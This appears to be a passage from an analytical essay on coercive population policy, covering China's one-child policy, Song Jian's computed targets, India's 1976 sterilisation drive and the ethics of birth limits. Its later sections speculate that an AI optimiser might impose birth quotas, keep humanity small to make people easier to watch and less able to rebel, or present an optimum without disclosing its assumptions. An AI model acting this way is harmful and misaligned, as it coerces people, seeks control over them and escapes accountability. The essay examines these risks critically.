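Olsder and Strijbos, in *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, treated the question as an engineering control problem, like steering a rocket. Planners would adjust the number of births to change the population's age profile and reach a smaller population as quickly as possible. If nothing else mattered, they would simply cut births at once to the number that the smaller population needs, then wait one full lifespan for everyone born earlier to die.

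For some decades this would leave too few workers to support the old. Olsder and Strijbos therefore required people of working age to always make up at least a set share of the population. In one example, which they call unrealistic, nobody dies early, people work during the first half of their lives, and workers have to be at least a third of the population. There must then be at least one worker for every two retired people, so each half-lifespan needs at least half as many births as the one before. Planners who want to cut births to an eighth must first cut them to a half, then to a quarter. Olsder and Strijbos set aside the social and political question of how to make births fall.

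Their work was inspired by the Club of Rome, which had commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. Song met the Club's ideas again in 1978 at a congress of control scientists in Helsinki. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who has done the most to reconstruct these events, describes great fervour at the congress about what control science could do for the world. The blog post *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* quotes the passage. Olsder saw Song there too. He learned what Song had done with the idea only in 2008, when a journalist called him about Greenhalgh's book *Just One Child*.

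### Counting women by age

Song used a standard tool of population biology, the McKendrick equation. Wang, Dessalles and Chou (2022), in *Modelling the impact of birth control policies on China's population and age*, set it out for women only, since the number of women largely determines the number of births. If *f*(*t*, *a*) is the number of women of age *a* at time *t*, then:

- ∂*f*/∂*t* + ∂*f*/∂*a* = −*μ*(*a*) × *f*(*t*, *a*)
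- *f*(*t*, 0) = *η* × ∫ *β*(*a*) × *f*(*t*, *a*) d*a*

The first line means that everybody ages at the same speed and people die at a rate *μ* that depends on their age. The second line gives the number of newborn girls. It multiplies the number of women of each age by the birth rate at that age, *β*, adds these up across all ages, and multiplies the total by the share of babies who are girls, *η*. In China in 1981, that share was about 0.48.

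In an invented example, 10 million women are 29 this year and one in 1,000 of them dies, so next year there will be 9.99 million women aged 30. If 15% of the 29-year-olds have a baby this year, they add 1.5 million babies, of whom 720,000 are girls. A computer starts with the country's actual age profile and repeats this calculation for every age and every year up to the date that interests the planners.

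The effects of small differences in family size grow quickly over generations. Suppose every girl survives and has one child. Then 1,000 newborn girls will have 480 daughters, who will have 230 daughters, who will have 111. After three generations, the number of girls born has fallen to about 11% of the original.

| Children per woman | Daughters per woman | Newborn girls after three generations (start = 100) |
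|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 37 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 88 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 299 |

About 48% of newborns are girls, so the number of girls holds steady from one generation to the next when women have an average of 1 ÷ 0.48, or about 2.1, children each. Demographers call this replacement level. Deaths before motherhood raise the figure slightly. The total population changes much more slowly than the number of newborns because people from earlier, larger generations live for decades. A young country can keep growing for years after its families have become small.

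Chinese women were having a little under three children each by the late 1970s, down from almost six in 1970. In 1980, Song and his colleague Li projected that China would have more than three billion people by 2050 if women continued to have three children each. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, report that Song's group put the optimum population for about 2080 at 700 million or less, though China already had nearly a billion people. Other accounts usually give a range of 650 to 700 million, which couples would reach by having one child each for the next 20 to 40 years.

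### What the calculation took as given

The McKendrick equation relates births to population size, but it does not determine which size is best. If the planners had entered a target of 1.5 billion, the computer would have found the birth rate for that just as readily. The figure of 700 million had to come from separate assumptions about how many people China's land, water and economy could support. Those assumptions were the weakest part of the argument, and checking the mathematics, which was sound, would not have exposed them. Whyte and colleagues call the group's claims pseudo-scientific and say that the Western ideas behind them have since been largely discredited.

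The scientists also worked from poor data. China had not held a census since 1964, and the political scientist White (2016) describes their figures as faulty and inadequate in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*.

In the equation, the planner sets the birth rate. The equation leaves out couples who hide a pregnancy, bribe a clerk or want a son to work the farm. The share of girls is also fixed, though the policy would change it.

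The calculation tracks every age, so it showed that the population would grow older. In Wang and colleagues' version, the most common age among women in the long run rises from zero to about 65 as the rules approach a strict one-child limit. Olsder and Strijbos had guarded against ageing with their constraint on the share of workers. China's leaders also knew that ageing would come, but they wrote in the open letter of 1980 that it would not appear for at least 40 years, and that in 30 years, once growth had eased, the country could adopt a different policy.

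### How far the calculation caused the policy

In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that Song boldly and arbitrarily adapted the Club of Rome's work, used it to redefine China's population problem, and persuaded the leaders that one child for everyone was the only solution. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), she had traced the policy's core ideas to Western science, contrary to the common American view that the policy was simply the product of a communist regime.

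Song's position helped him as much as his results did. Leaders who wanted to move on from the Cultural Revolution were eager to base decisions on science, and they trusted the people who built their missiles. He also had access to far faster computers than the demographers who disagreed with him had. He "wowed" the audience at key meetings with computer projections, according to Marketplace's (2010) retelling of Greenhalgh's book. Greenhalgh accepts that his intervention did some good by breaking a political deadlock over population.

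Whyte and colleagues draw on her work but emphasise how much birth planning took place before Song appeared. Mao said in 1957 that producing humans needed a plan just as producing cloth and steel did. In 1971 the government set targets for population growth, and its "later, longer, fewer" campaign made couples marry late, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Birth planning workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles. They harassed women who became pregnant without permission until the women agreed to an abortion, and threatened to deny the baby the registration needed for ration coupons and school. Abortions rose from 5.4 million in 1978 to 7.9 million in 1979, before the one-child policy had formally begun.

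The leaders were also considering a one-child limit as early as 1978, to make income per head grow faster. In February 1980, Deng Xiaoping set a target of 1.2 billion people by 2000 to support his goal of quadrupling income per head, according to The China Story's *Population and the Economy*. Song's group published its proposal in the *People's Daily* the following month. White notes that urban women were already having only about 1.5 children each by 1978. Olsder is sure that the policy would have come without him, perhaps in a slightly different form or at another time.

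The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Leaders were already using force to limit births without the calculation, but they still had to choose between a limit of one child and two, and there was a serious proposal for two. In 1979 the scholar Liang Zhongtang suggested letting every couple have a second child, provided they married late and waited long enough between births. John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated in 1985 that his plan could have kept China under 1.2 billion in 2000. China could therefore have met Deng's target without a one-child limit, although the scientists had told him otherwise. But Song's group claimed that China could reach the 2080 optimum only if women had closer to one child than two. The calculation's main effect was probably to rule out Liang's alternative.

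### Enforcement

The state exempted ethnic minorities, about a tenth of the population, from the limit, and many poor rural areas had exceptions. But every couple needed a permit to have a baby. Women had to attend regular gynaecological examinations, and officials pressed any woman who was pregnant without a permit to have an abortion immediately. In towns, couples who broke the rules could lose their jobs.

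Villagers had more reason to resist. They had no pensions, and a daughter usually joined her husband's family when she married, so a couple without a son could end up destitute in old age. White describes women leaving their villages until the baby was born, families bribing officials for permits, and some people attacking or killing family-planning workers. Others killed newborn girls. At worst, officials forced women onto trucks and took them to the township, where medical staff carried out abortions and sterilisations.

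When people resisted, the state stepped up enforcement, launching a sterilisation campaign in late 1982 to eliminate all third and later births. In 1983, doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. Under pressure to meet their quotas, officials sterilised many women who had finished having children years earlier and were already using contraception, which raised the count but prevented hardly any births.

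Even so, fertility fluctuated for most of the 1980s, dropping in 1980 and then rising again. This was partly because the new policy concentrated on the number of children and neglected late marriage, which the campaign of the 1970s had enforced. A new marriage law also made it easier for couples to marry younger than that campaign had allowed. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, and Whyte and colleagues cite an estimate that earlier marriage accounted for at least 16% of the rise in fertility in 1981.

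In 1984 the government began allowing rural couples whose first child was a girl to have a second child after a few years. This produced an average limit of about 1.5 children. Enforcement later became more effective because the state made local party secretaries responsible for it. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or even his post, however well his district had done on everything else. This gave the birth target something close to lexical priority over an official's other goals.

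Goodhart's law applied here too. Fines of several years' income gave parents a strong reason to hide children, and targets gave officials a reason not to find them. The demographer Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, says this has made it doubtful that China's birth reports are complete. The state needed accurate birth figures to know whether its policy was still necessary, but its penalties made those figures less reliable.

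### Missing girls, ageing and the reversal

Parents who were limited to one or two children and needed a son increasingly used ultrasound scans and abortion to get one. Women normally have about 106 boys for every 100 girls, but in China the ratio reached about 121 in 2004 and was still 111 in the 2020 census. At a ratio of 121, girls make up about 45% of births instead of 48%. Under a strict one-child limit, the number of newborn girls would then fall to 9% of its original level after three generations, instead of 11%. An optimiser using Song's equation would have counted this further fall as progress towards its target.

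The birth limit was only one cause of the skewed sex ratio. Olsder points out that Chinese parents preferred boys long before 1980, and South Korea, which never had a one-child limit, also had a badly skewed ratio in the 1990s. Some of the missing girls were alive but unregistered. Still, the government openly accepted the idea that a daughter was not enough when it let rural couples have a second child only if their first was a girl.

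Fertility fell below replacement level around 1990, but the limit stayed for another 25 years. The government began to relax it in 2013 and raised it to two children for all couples in 2015. In 2021 the government raised the limit to three, where it officially remains, but abolished the fines for exceeding it.

Births have continued to fall, from 10.62 million in 2021 to 7.92 million in 2025, despite a slight recovery to 9.54 million in 2024, according to Business Today's *China records 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025*. The total population shrank in 2025 for the fourth year in a row, to 1.404 billion. By then 323 million people, or 23% of the population, were over 60, according to AP's *China's population dips again as births drop to lowest rate since 1949*. Experts estimate that women now have about one child each, which is the number Song wanted, but the government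 now wants them to have more.

The state now uses money and services where it once used quotas. Since 2025 it has paid parents 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three, and it waives fees for the last year of kindergarten. It also now taxes condoms and no longer taxes matchmakers. Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026) reports that more than 25 million young children had received the 2026 subsidy by August, and officials promised more nurseries and children's doctors in September. Governments can prevent births by force much more easily than they can persuade people to have children they don't want. These measures have not brought a lasting rise in births so far, though most of the payments are too recent to judge.

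### How many births the limits prevented

Chinese officials have long said that the country's birth limits prevented 400 million births. The number is based on a study that the state's birth planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. Its researchers fitted a straight line to China's birth rates between 1950 and 1970, extended it to 1998, and compared the births it projected with the actual births. They estimated that 338 million births had been prevented since 1970. Officials later raised the number to 400 million, and some of their statements credited all of it to the one-child policy, which began about ten years after 1970.

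Whyte and colleagues call this claim "entirely bogus". They argue that the line falls far too slowly, because birth rates dropped sharply after 1970 in many countries that set no compulsory limits. They compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea. By 1998 the line stood at 28.4 births per 1,000 people, while the average for the 16 countries was 22.0 and China's real rate was about 15.6. In a population of roughly 1.25 billion, the official method therefore gives about 16 million prevented births for that year, and the comparison with the 16 countries gives about 8 million.

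They also object that most of the fall in fertility came before 1980, and that China's economy then grew much faster than those of the 16 countries. People tend to have fewer children as they become richer, better educated and more urban, so China's birth rate would probably have fallen further than the group's average even without the limits. Two of these critics, Wang and Cai, estimate that the one-child policy itself prevented about 100 million births.

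Stuart Gietel-Basten, Xuehui Han and Yuan Cheng reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by a different method. They built a "synthetic China", a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match China's development and fertility before the limits began, and tracked it over the following years. They found that the campaign of the 1970s made a large difference, but that if China had kept that milder policy and developed normally, its fertility and population would have been statistically very similar to those under the one-child limit.

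Goodkind replied to the earlier critics using their own comparison with 16 countries. They had never calculated a total from it, so he did. His total was higher than the official figure, partly because he extended the count to 2015 and measured missing people rather than missing births, which includes the children that the unborn would have had. He also compared China with Vietnam, which he considers the most similar country. Vietnam had its own two-child policy, so this comparison leaves out whatever effect a milder policy has and gives a lower number.

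| Estimate | What it counts | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| Official study, late 1990s | Births prevented by all limits, 1970–1998 | 338 |
| Official claim, 2006 | Births prevented over about 30 years | 400 |
| Wang and Cai | Births prevented by the one-child policy | About 100 |
| Goodkind, compared with Vietnam | People missing in 2015 because of all limits | 360 |
| Goodkind, compared with 16 countries | People missing in 2015 because of all limits | 520 |
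| Goodkind, compared with 16 countries | People missing in 2015 because of the one-child policy | 400 |

The remaining disagreement is mainly about the role of economic growth. Goodkind compared countries at similar income levels and concluded that China's fertility fell very low two or three decades too early for growth to explain it. He thinks that without the limits, most mothers in the last 25 years of the policy would have had two children, rather than the average of about 1.5. Births kept falling after 2015, which seems to count against his view, since most couples who are allowed a second child don't have one. But the policy may itself have led people who grew up in one-child families, among many others like their own, to want fewer children.

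The state's efforts to limit births since 1970 have plausibly prevented several hundred million births, counting those in later generations. The claim that the one-child limit alone prevented 400 million is much weaker, because it assumes that China's birth rate would otherwise have followed that of 16 countries whose economies mostly grew far more slowly. Nobody can observe China without the limits, so the estimates will always depend on which country or mix of countries researchers compare it with.

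### Spacing births instead

In 2022, Wang and colleagues returned to Song's equation to ask whether a milder rule would have stopped population growth. In their model, women could have any number of children but had to wait a fixed time between births. They separated women with no children from those with at least one, and tracked the time since each mother's last birth. A mother's birth rate is zero until the waiting time is over, then goes back to the normal rate for her age.

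The calculation used a natural gap of two years between births when no rule applied, because many Chinese mothers breastfed for a long time, which delays the next pregnancy. With that gap and the birth and death rates of 1981, the population grows by about 0.5% a year in the long run. It actually grew by 1.46% that year, partly because so many women were young. If the wait between births is longer than about 3.22 years, or 39 months, the population eventually shrinks. The first extra months of waiting reduce growth the most. A very long wait has the same effect as a strict one-child limit, because women reach the end of their fertile years before the wait is over.

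China already had such a rule in the 1970s, when its campaign required at least four years between births, longer than the gap needed in the model, along with late marriage and a limit of two or three children. If couples had kept to those rules, the same equation that supported the one-child policy would have predicted an eventual population decline without it. From the 1980s, Yicheng county in Shanxi province tried a similar policy, letting couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births. Its population grew more slowly than that of China as a whole.

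Wang and colleagues argue that people would have accepted a spacing rule more easily and that it would have done less harm to the sex ratio and the balance of ages. This is plausible, since a couple whose first child was a girl could wait and have another. But they assume in their model that everybody obeys, and ending growth in the long run is a weaker goal than reaching 700 million by 2080. They also describe the rules of the 1970s as encouraged and not enforced, but evidence of menstrual records and pressure to abort contradicts this. A state that enforced a 39-month gap would still have had to decide what to do about a woman who became pregnant after 20 months.

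### Computed targets and the people who carry them out

Song's figure of 700 million was a proxy for what the leaders wanted, a richer country, which a smaller population was supposed to help bring about. If China had reached 1.5 billion people by 2000, as the open letter warned, instead of 1.2 billion, its economy would have had to be 25% larger to provide the same average income. That would have taken about 1.1 percentage points of extra growth a year for 20 years. This is a real cost, but even on the pessimistic assumption that the additional people produced nothing, it is small compared with the growth that China's market reforms went on to bring. A government that had compared the two might have concluded that sterilising millions of people was a poor way to raise incomes.

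The computer made that comparison less likely. It calculated exact figures for births and population, which the engineers had an equation for, but not the effect of a forced abortion on a family. Few officials could check a missile scientist's program, though they could argue with a demographer's opinion. An AI system advising a government today could have the same effect if it reported an optimum without showing who had chosen the goal and what the formula left out.

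The case is much weaker evidence about machine rule, because people chose the target and enforced it. Chinese officials had been coercing women for years before Song did his calculations, and India forcibly sterilised many of its citizens in the mid-1970s without any computed optimum. The policy also aimed at prosperity within a generation rather than the survival of humanity, so it doesn't show how a ruler with a survival objective would treat births.

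It is also hard to say whether a machine would have done better or worse. It might have detected from the birth figures around 1990 that the limit was no longer needed, since it would have had no career or past decision to defend. But under human enforcement, neighbours kept quiet about hidden daughters, clerks took bribes, and the leaders relaxed the rule in 1984 after villagers had fought it for several years. A machine with access to every clinic and school register could have found most of the hidden children, and it would have relaxed the limit only if its formula gave weight to the villagers' resistance.

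## Whether a survival objective would call for coercive population policy

China's leaders limited births to make the country richer within a generation. A machine with a survival objective would plan for the whole world over centuries, but it might still impose quotas and birth permits, because an optimiser would have an unusually strong incentive to control population.

### Why population tempts an optimiser

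In the early 1970s the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren helped to popularise a simple way of breaking down environmental damage:

damage = number of people × consumption per person × damage per unit consumed

If the other two factors stay the same, 10% fewer people do 10% less damage, whether the damage is carbon dioxide, ploughed land or overfishing. Without reducing the population, an optimiser would need a separate policy for each. Mackenbach (2022), in *The elephant in the room of 'planetary health'*, says that rising consumption per person has done more of the damage so far, but that population growth has contributed significantly and makes the rest harder to fix.

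People are also easy to count. Most governments register births, but they don't track the health of rivers in the same way. A government can change the number of births by pressuring people who have little power to refuse. A poor woman expecting her third child usually has to deal with the village clinic alone, without lobbyists like those that airlines and oil companies employ.

She is also the wrong person to choose if the aim is to save resources. Oxfam's report *Climate Equality* (2023) estimates that the richest tenth of humanity caused half of all carbon dioxide emissions in 2019, and the poorest half caused 8%. The average person in the richest tenth therefore emitted about 31 times as much as the average person in the poorest half. If children live much as their parents do, preventing one birth in the richer group would avoid about as much carbon dioxide as preventing 31 in the poorer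 one. An optimiser that scored only the number of people would count all these births equally and prevent the easiest ones.

The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody suggests in an online essay that a superintelligent machine might have another motive for keeping the human population small, which is that fewer people are easier to watch and less likely to rebel. This is speculation, but it fits the tendency of very different systems to protect their own position, and the motive would apply even if resources were plentiful.

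### Fewer people or more

An optimiser would first have to determine whether a smaller or larger population would make humanity more likely to survive. Many ecologists would say smaller. A 2024 review, *Net benefit of smaller human populations to environmental integrity*, links population growth to climate disruption, species loss and the spread of disease. In *Circling the drain* (2022), Ehrlich and two other biologists warn that civilisation will collapse unless humanity shrinks its demands on nature. They call for lower birth rates, especially among the wealthy and middle classes, who consume too much.

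Some economists think the greater danger is having too few people. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) points out that the future might not hold the vast number of people that longtermists think it could. Most people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) assumes that women everywhere will eventually have an average of 1.66 children, below the 2.04 needed to keep the population steady. Each generation would then be about 81% as large as the one before. After 20 generations, or roughly 600 years, a generation would be less than 2% as large as the first.

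More people also produce more inventions, which everyone can use. In Budolfson and colleagues' model, a world that stops its population from shrinking is over 10% more productive by 2200 than one that lets it shrink. But it is poorer per person for the first few decades, because raising children costs money long before they start earning.

Whether a survival objective favours more or fewer people depends partly on how its designers define survival. If the aim is to stay within ecological limits, there is a case for fewer people. If the aim is to fulfil humanity's potential, and the formula counts future lives, there is a case for more. If the aim is only to avoid extinction, the difference between eight and ten billion people hardly matters today, although a larger population might leave more survivors after a disaster. But a fertility rate that stays below replacement would eventually end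 the species, so a system that prevented births for a century might later have to compel them.

In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania banned most abortions and restricted contraception because it wanted a larger population. Average fertility rose from 1.9 children per woman to about 3.7 within a year, then fell again as women found illegal ways to end pregnancies. Doctors examined women at their workplaces to detect pregnancies early. By the time the regime fell in 1989, around 10,000 women had died, mostly from unsafe abortions. Ceaușescu wanted more births and China's leaders wanted fewer, but both treated women's bodies as the means of reaching a national target.

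### How slowly population responds

The UN's current population projections come from UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024*. Budget cuts have pushed the next edition into 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100, as IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports.

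Other forecasts vary a good deal. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a later and higher peak, 10.6 billion in 2092. The Lancet's *World population likely to shrink after mid-century* (2020) forecast 9.7 billion people in 2064 and 8.8 billion by 2100. In a UN scenario with low birth rates, population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. Wood Mackenzie doesn't expect the UN to adopt such a low main forecast, but notes in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026) that China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024.

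Suppose a world ruler decided to reduce the world's population by force. Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, calculated how long this would take. They started with the 2013 population, divided by age, and projected it year by year under different birth and death rates, much as Song Jian had done for China.

| Scenario | World population in 2100 (billions) |
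|---|---|
| Fertility falls slowly to two children per woman and death rates halve | 10.4 |
| Two billion people die within five years in the middle of the century | 8.4 |
| No woman has an unintended birth | 7.3 |
| Fertility falls to one child per woman by 2100 | About 7 |
| Six billion people die within five years in the 2040s | 5.1 |
| Fertility falls to one child per woman by 2045 and death rates stop improving | 3.5 |

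In the slower one-child scenario, world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2056 and falls to about 7 billion by 2100. The UN's low scenario follows almost the same path without assuming any coercion. A ruler who imposed a worldwide one-child limit could therefore do as Chinese officials did and claim credit for a decline that might have happened anyway.

The scenario without unintended births ends up close to the same number. Bradshaw and Brook start from an estimate that 33 million of the world's 208 million pregnancies in 2008 led to unplanned births, and remove that share of births every year. This overstates how many births could be prevented, because some unplanned births are only mistimed and the women would have had those children later, and because no contraceptive programme reaches everyone. Still, a policy that helps women have only the children they want could achieve much of what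 the slower one-child limit does.

Even the disasters change the total population less than one might expect. It responds slowly, as in China, because the large generations already alive take decades to die out. Bradshaw and Brook also assume a baby boom after the disasters, so the population they project after six billion deaths may be too high.

### Halving the world's births

The timing matters most for climate change, where governments have only a few decades. According to *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, which uses the UN's figures, the world has 8.30 billion people in 2026, of whom 642 million are under five. That is about 128 million children for each year of age. If a world government halved births for 25 years, it would prevent roughly:

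64 million × 25 = 1.6 billion people

Мой ГОРОД's *Население Земли приблизится к 10 миллиардам* reports that the UN's medium projection for 2050 is 9.66 billion people. Subtracting 1.6 billion leaves about 8.1 billion, which is 17% below the projection but only 3% below today's population. If emissions per person stayed the same, total emissions would also be only 3% below today's.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2023 synthesis report found that carbon dioxide emissions have to fall by about 73% between 2019 and 2050 in typical pathways that keep warming below 2°C, and by 99% for 1.5°C. The most drastic birth policy in history would therefore achieve only a small part of the cut needed. Even the 3% estimate overstates its effect, because all the missing people would be under 25 and most of them would have lived in countries with low emissions.

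Budolfson and colleagues explain why waiting longer doesn't help much. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. In the simplest version of their model:

total = past emissions + *E* ÷ (*d* − *g*)

Here *E* is this year's emissions, *d* is the rate at which emissions per person fall each year, and *g* is the growth rate of the population. Past emissions equal about 50 times this year's. If emissions per person fall by 1.8% a year and the population shrinks by 0.2% a year, future emissions come to *E* ÷ 0.02, which is also 50 times this year's. If the population holds steady instead, they come to *E* ÷ 0.018, or about 56 times. The larger population therefore raises total past and future emissions from 100 to about 106 times this year's. The difference is small because each person is emitting far less by the time the two populations differ much.

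Their full model produces a similar result. They compared the shrinking world with one in which every country immediately raised its fertility to at least replacement level, so that the population eventually settled at 13.5 billion. The two populations don't differ by more than 10% until 2080. By 2200 the larger one is nearly twice the size of the smaller, but warming is only 0.08°C greater, at 4.25°C instead of 4.17°C. With much slower progress on emissions, the difference in warming is 0.47°C.

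An earlier study by Gregory Casey and Oded Galor seems to contradict this. It found that lower fertility could reduce annual emissions by 35% by 2100. Budolfson and colleagues accept that this may be right, but a 35% cut in emissions in 2100 is small compared with everything people will have emitted by then.

The paper is not yet peer-reviewed, and the Musk Foundation, whose founder often warns about falling birth rates, helped fund it. Kuruc, who co-wrote it, has since gone further, arguing in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (2026) that complacency about population decline may even work against climate goals. But Bradshaw and Brook, who think the human population is already damaging the planet badly, also conclude that cutting births works too slowly, which makes that part of the argument easier to trust. The earlier paper's result covers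 only climate and income, though, and it assumes that emissions per person keep falling. A larger population could still take more land from other species.

Budolfson and colleagues also consider machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. More people could share the cost of removing it, so even a planner who cared only about temperature might prefer more births, depending on when the technology becomes available.

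A human government might decide from these figures that coercion isn't worth it. An optimiser that gave survival lexical priority could not make that trade-off, because it would have to act on a difference of 0.08°C if it calculated that this changed the odds of survival at all. A revised forecast for carbon removal could then switch its policy from forbidding births to requiring them.

### A scale of pressure

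Population policy ranges from biology lessons to surgery on people who have refused it. The measures differ in what happens to a woman who still wants another child after the government has acted.

| Measure | Example | If she still wants another child |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Keeping girls in school | She has the child and loses nothing |
| Contraception | Free clinics | She stops using it |
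| Incentives | Payments for having fewer children | She gives up the payment |
| Penalties | Fines, or the loss of a job | She has the child and pays for it |
| Force | Compulsory abortion or sterilisation | She can't have the child |

Payments and fines meant to limit births come closer to coercion for poor people. A month's wages for agreeing not to have another child is a bonus to a clerk, but a labourer whose children are hungry may feel unable to turn it down. A rich family can pay a fine and have another child anyway, while a poor family may have to go without because it can't afford the fine.

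Targets can also make a policy more coercive without any change in the law. If a nurse has to persuade 20 women a month and only 12 agree, she has a reason to mislead or threaten eight more. A quota for contraceptives supplied is less dangerous than one for sterilisations, but either gives a clinic a reason to ignore what women want.

### The moral case for limits

The ecologist Garrett Hardin wrote the most famous defence of coercive population policy, *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined herdsmen sharing a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the profit from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with the others, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought a welfare state turned having children into the same problem, because parents no longer bore the full cost of a large family. He argued that appeals to conscience would fail because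 people who ignored them would leave more descendants than those who responded.

His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He pointed out that most people dislike taxes but accept compulsory ones because voluntary ones would favour people with no conscience. The remedy depends on agreement, and a machine ruler that set its own quotas would coerce people without it.

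Hardin was also wrong about what people would do when left to choose. When he wrote, women had about five children on average. By 2025 the average was 2.2, according to Wood Mackenzie, and it had fallen steeply even in many countries without compulsory limits. Elinor Ostrom's evidence that villagers can manage a pasture without a ruler also weakens his comparison of population to a shared pasture.

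In their textbook *Ecoscience* (1977), Ehrlich, his wife Anne and Holdren suggested that UN agencies might develop into a "Planetary Regime" that would manage natural resources and perhaps determine the best population for the world and for each region. Governments might remain responsible for keeping to their share of the population, but the Regime would have some power to enforce the limits.

The book also reviewed measures as extreme as putting a sterilising drug in drinking water. Its authors preferred milder methods and listed serious objections to that one, so critics are unfair to present it as their plan. But they argued that compulsory limits could be lawful in the United States if a population crisis became severe enough. Holdren later became President Obama's science adviser, and in 2009 he told senators that he did not think it was a government's job to determine the best population.

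If an AI system replaced the Regime's officials, the result would be close to the machine rule that other writers propose. Either government would need a figure for the best world population size, and that figure would rest on even more guesses than China's did.

In *One Child* (2016), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that a government may limit couples to one child if large families threaten future people and milder policies fail. She accepts that people have an important interest in raising a family, but thinks one child is enough to satisfy it. She also argues that a right to do something doesn't extend to doing it in a way that seriously harms others. She would enforce the limit with penalties such as fines, but rules out forced abortion and sterilisation.

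The figures on timing count against the main condition of her argument. A second child born in 2030 adds little to warming if emissions per person fall quickly, and the parents could usually prevent more harm by flying less. A fine also punishes the child, who grows up in a poorer family although he broke no rule. And the state must eventually decide what to do about parents who can't pay.

In *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change* (2016), Colin Hickey, Travis Rieder and Jake Earl defend better access to education and contraception, campaigns to change how many children people want, and financial incentives, but not force or a limit on family size. Poor families would mainly be offered rewards, while rich families would face tax penalties, which puts more of the pressure on the people who emit most. The state would still be treating a future child as a burden, and some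 parents would resent that even if the tax were small, but people could still decide how many children to have.

### Bodies and rights

Most ways of reducing emissions, such as taxing petrol or closing a coal plant, don't interfere with anyone's body. But pregnancy happens inside a woman's body, so a state that enforces a maximum number of births must at some point either accept a refusal or have a doctor act against her will. Forcing her would violate her bodily integrity, the right to decide what others do to one's body. People who think of rights as constraints would say that no gain in the survival score can justify this.

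Sterilisation is often permanent, but population targets change. Chinese officials pressed women to be sterilised in 1983, and by 2021 the government was encouraging three-child families. A government can lower an excessive carbon tax in its next budget, but a woman of 50 can't have the children that an official prevented when she was 25. If experts disagree about whether survival requires more people or fewer, an irreversible method is a particularly bad choice.

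International agreements leave the decision to couples. In 1968, the year of Hardin's essay, a UN conference in Tehran declared that parents have a basic human right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and when. The word "responsibly" is open to interpretation, and Conly would rely on that. But in Cairo in 1994, 179 governments adopted a programme that opposed coercion in family planning. *Population policies, programmes and the environment* describes how donors moved away from demographic aims and towards fully voluntary health services that respond to individual needs. The same change left fewer people considering what these programmes did for the environment, which was a drawback for those who wanted slower population growth.

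Most of the burden of a coercive policy falls on people with the least power. Women bear more of the physical risk, and poor families lose more when they lose a child who would have supported them in old age. *Circling the drain* calls for more equality so that nobody bears more than a fair share of the change. A machine could include fairness in its formula, but it would then need to prevent far more births among the rich than among the poor, and the rich are best able to resist or move away.

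### India's sterilisation drive

India tried quotas on a vast scale during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended many civil liberties and jailed her opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his main causes. In April 1976 the government announced a population policy that tied part of its funding for states to their family planning results and allowed them to pass laws for compulsory sterilisation. No such law took effect, but officials still used force to get people sterilised.

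India's central government set a target of 4.3 million sterilisations for the year beginning April 1976. Several state governments chose higher targets to please the central government, and divided them among their districts. District officials passed them on to the police, health workers and schoolteachers, some of whom lost their pay if they didn't bring in enough people. Officials withheld licences, loans and ration cards from men who couldn't show a sterilisation certificate. In some places police rounded up villagers and took them to camps where doctors operated on them. In Muzaffarnagar, a northern town, police shot people who protested.

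Doctors performed 8.3 million sterilisations in 1976–77, up from about 2.7 million the year before and nearly double the target. About three quarters were on men. The Shah Commission, which later investigated the Emergency, counted 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. As in China, quotas rewarded officials for the number of operations, so sterilising an elderly man or a man who already had all the children he wanted counted as much as sterilising anyone else.

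Nobody in Delhi needed to order each abuse. An official who passed a quota down could say he had only asked for results, and the teacher at the bottom could say he had no choice. An AI system would fit easily into this chain. It could set every district's quota and check the results each evening, while people carried out any physical force.

Gandhi called an election for March 1977. Her Congress party fell from the 352 seats it had won in 1971 to 154, and she lost her own seat. In Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two northern states where the sterilisation campaign had been especially forceful, Congress won none of the 139 seats. It did well in the south, where the campaign had been milder. Voters were also angry about censorship and the arrests, so sterilisation doesn't explain the whole defeat, but politicians concluded that forcing it on people lost votes. Sterilisations fell below one million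 the following year.

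## Who answers for decisions an algorithm makes

Indian voters could punish Indira Gandhi for the sterilisation drive because they knew who ran the government. If an AI system had set the quotas, voters would have had no obvious person to remove, and a new prime minister might not have been able to change the quotas.

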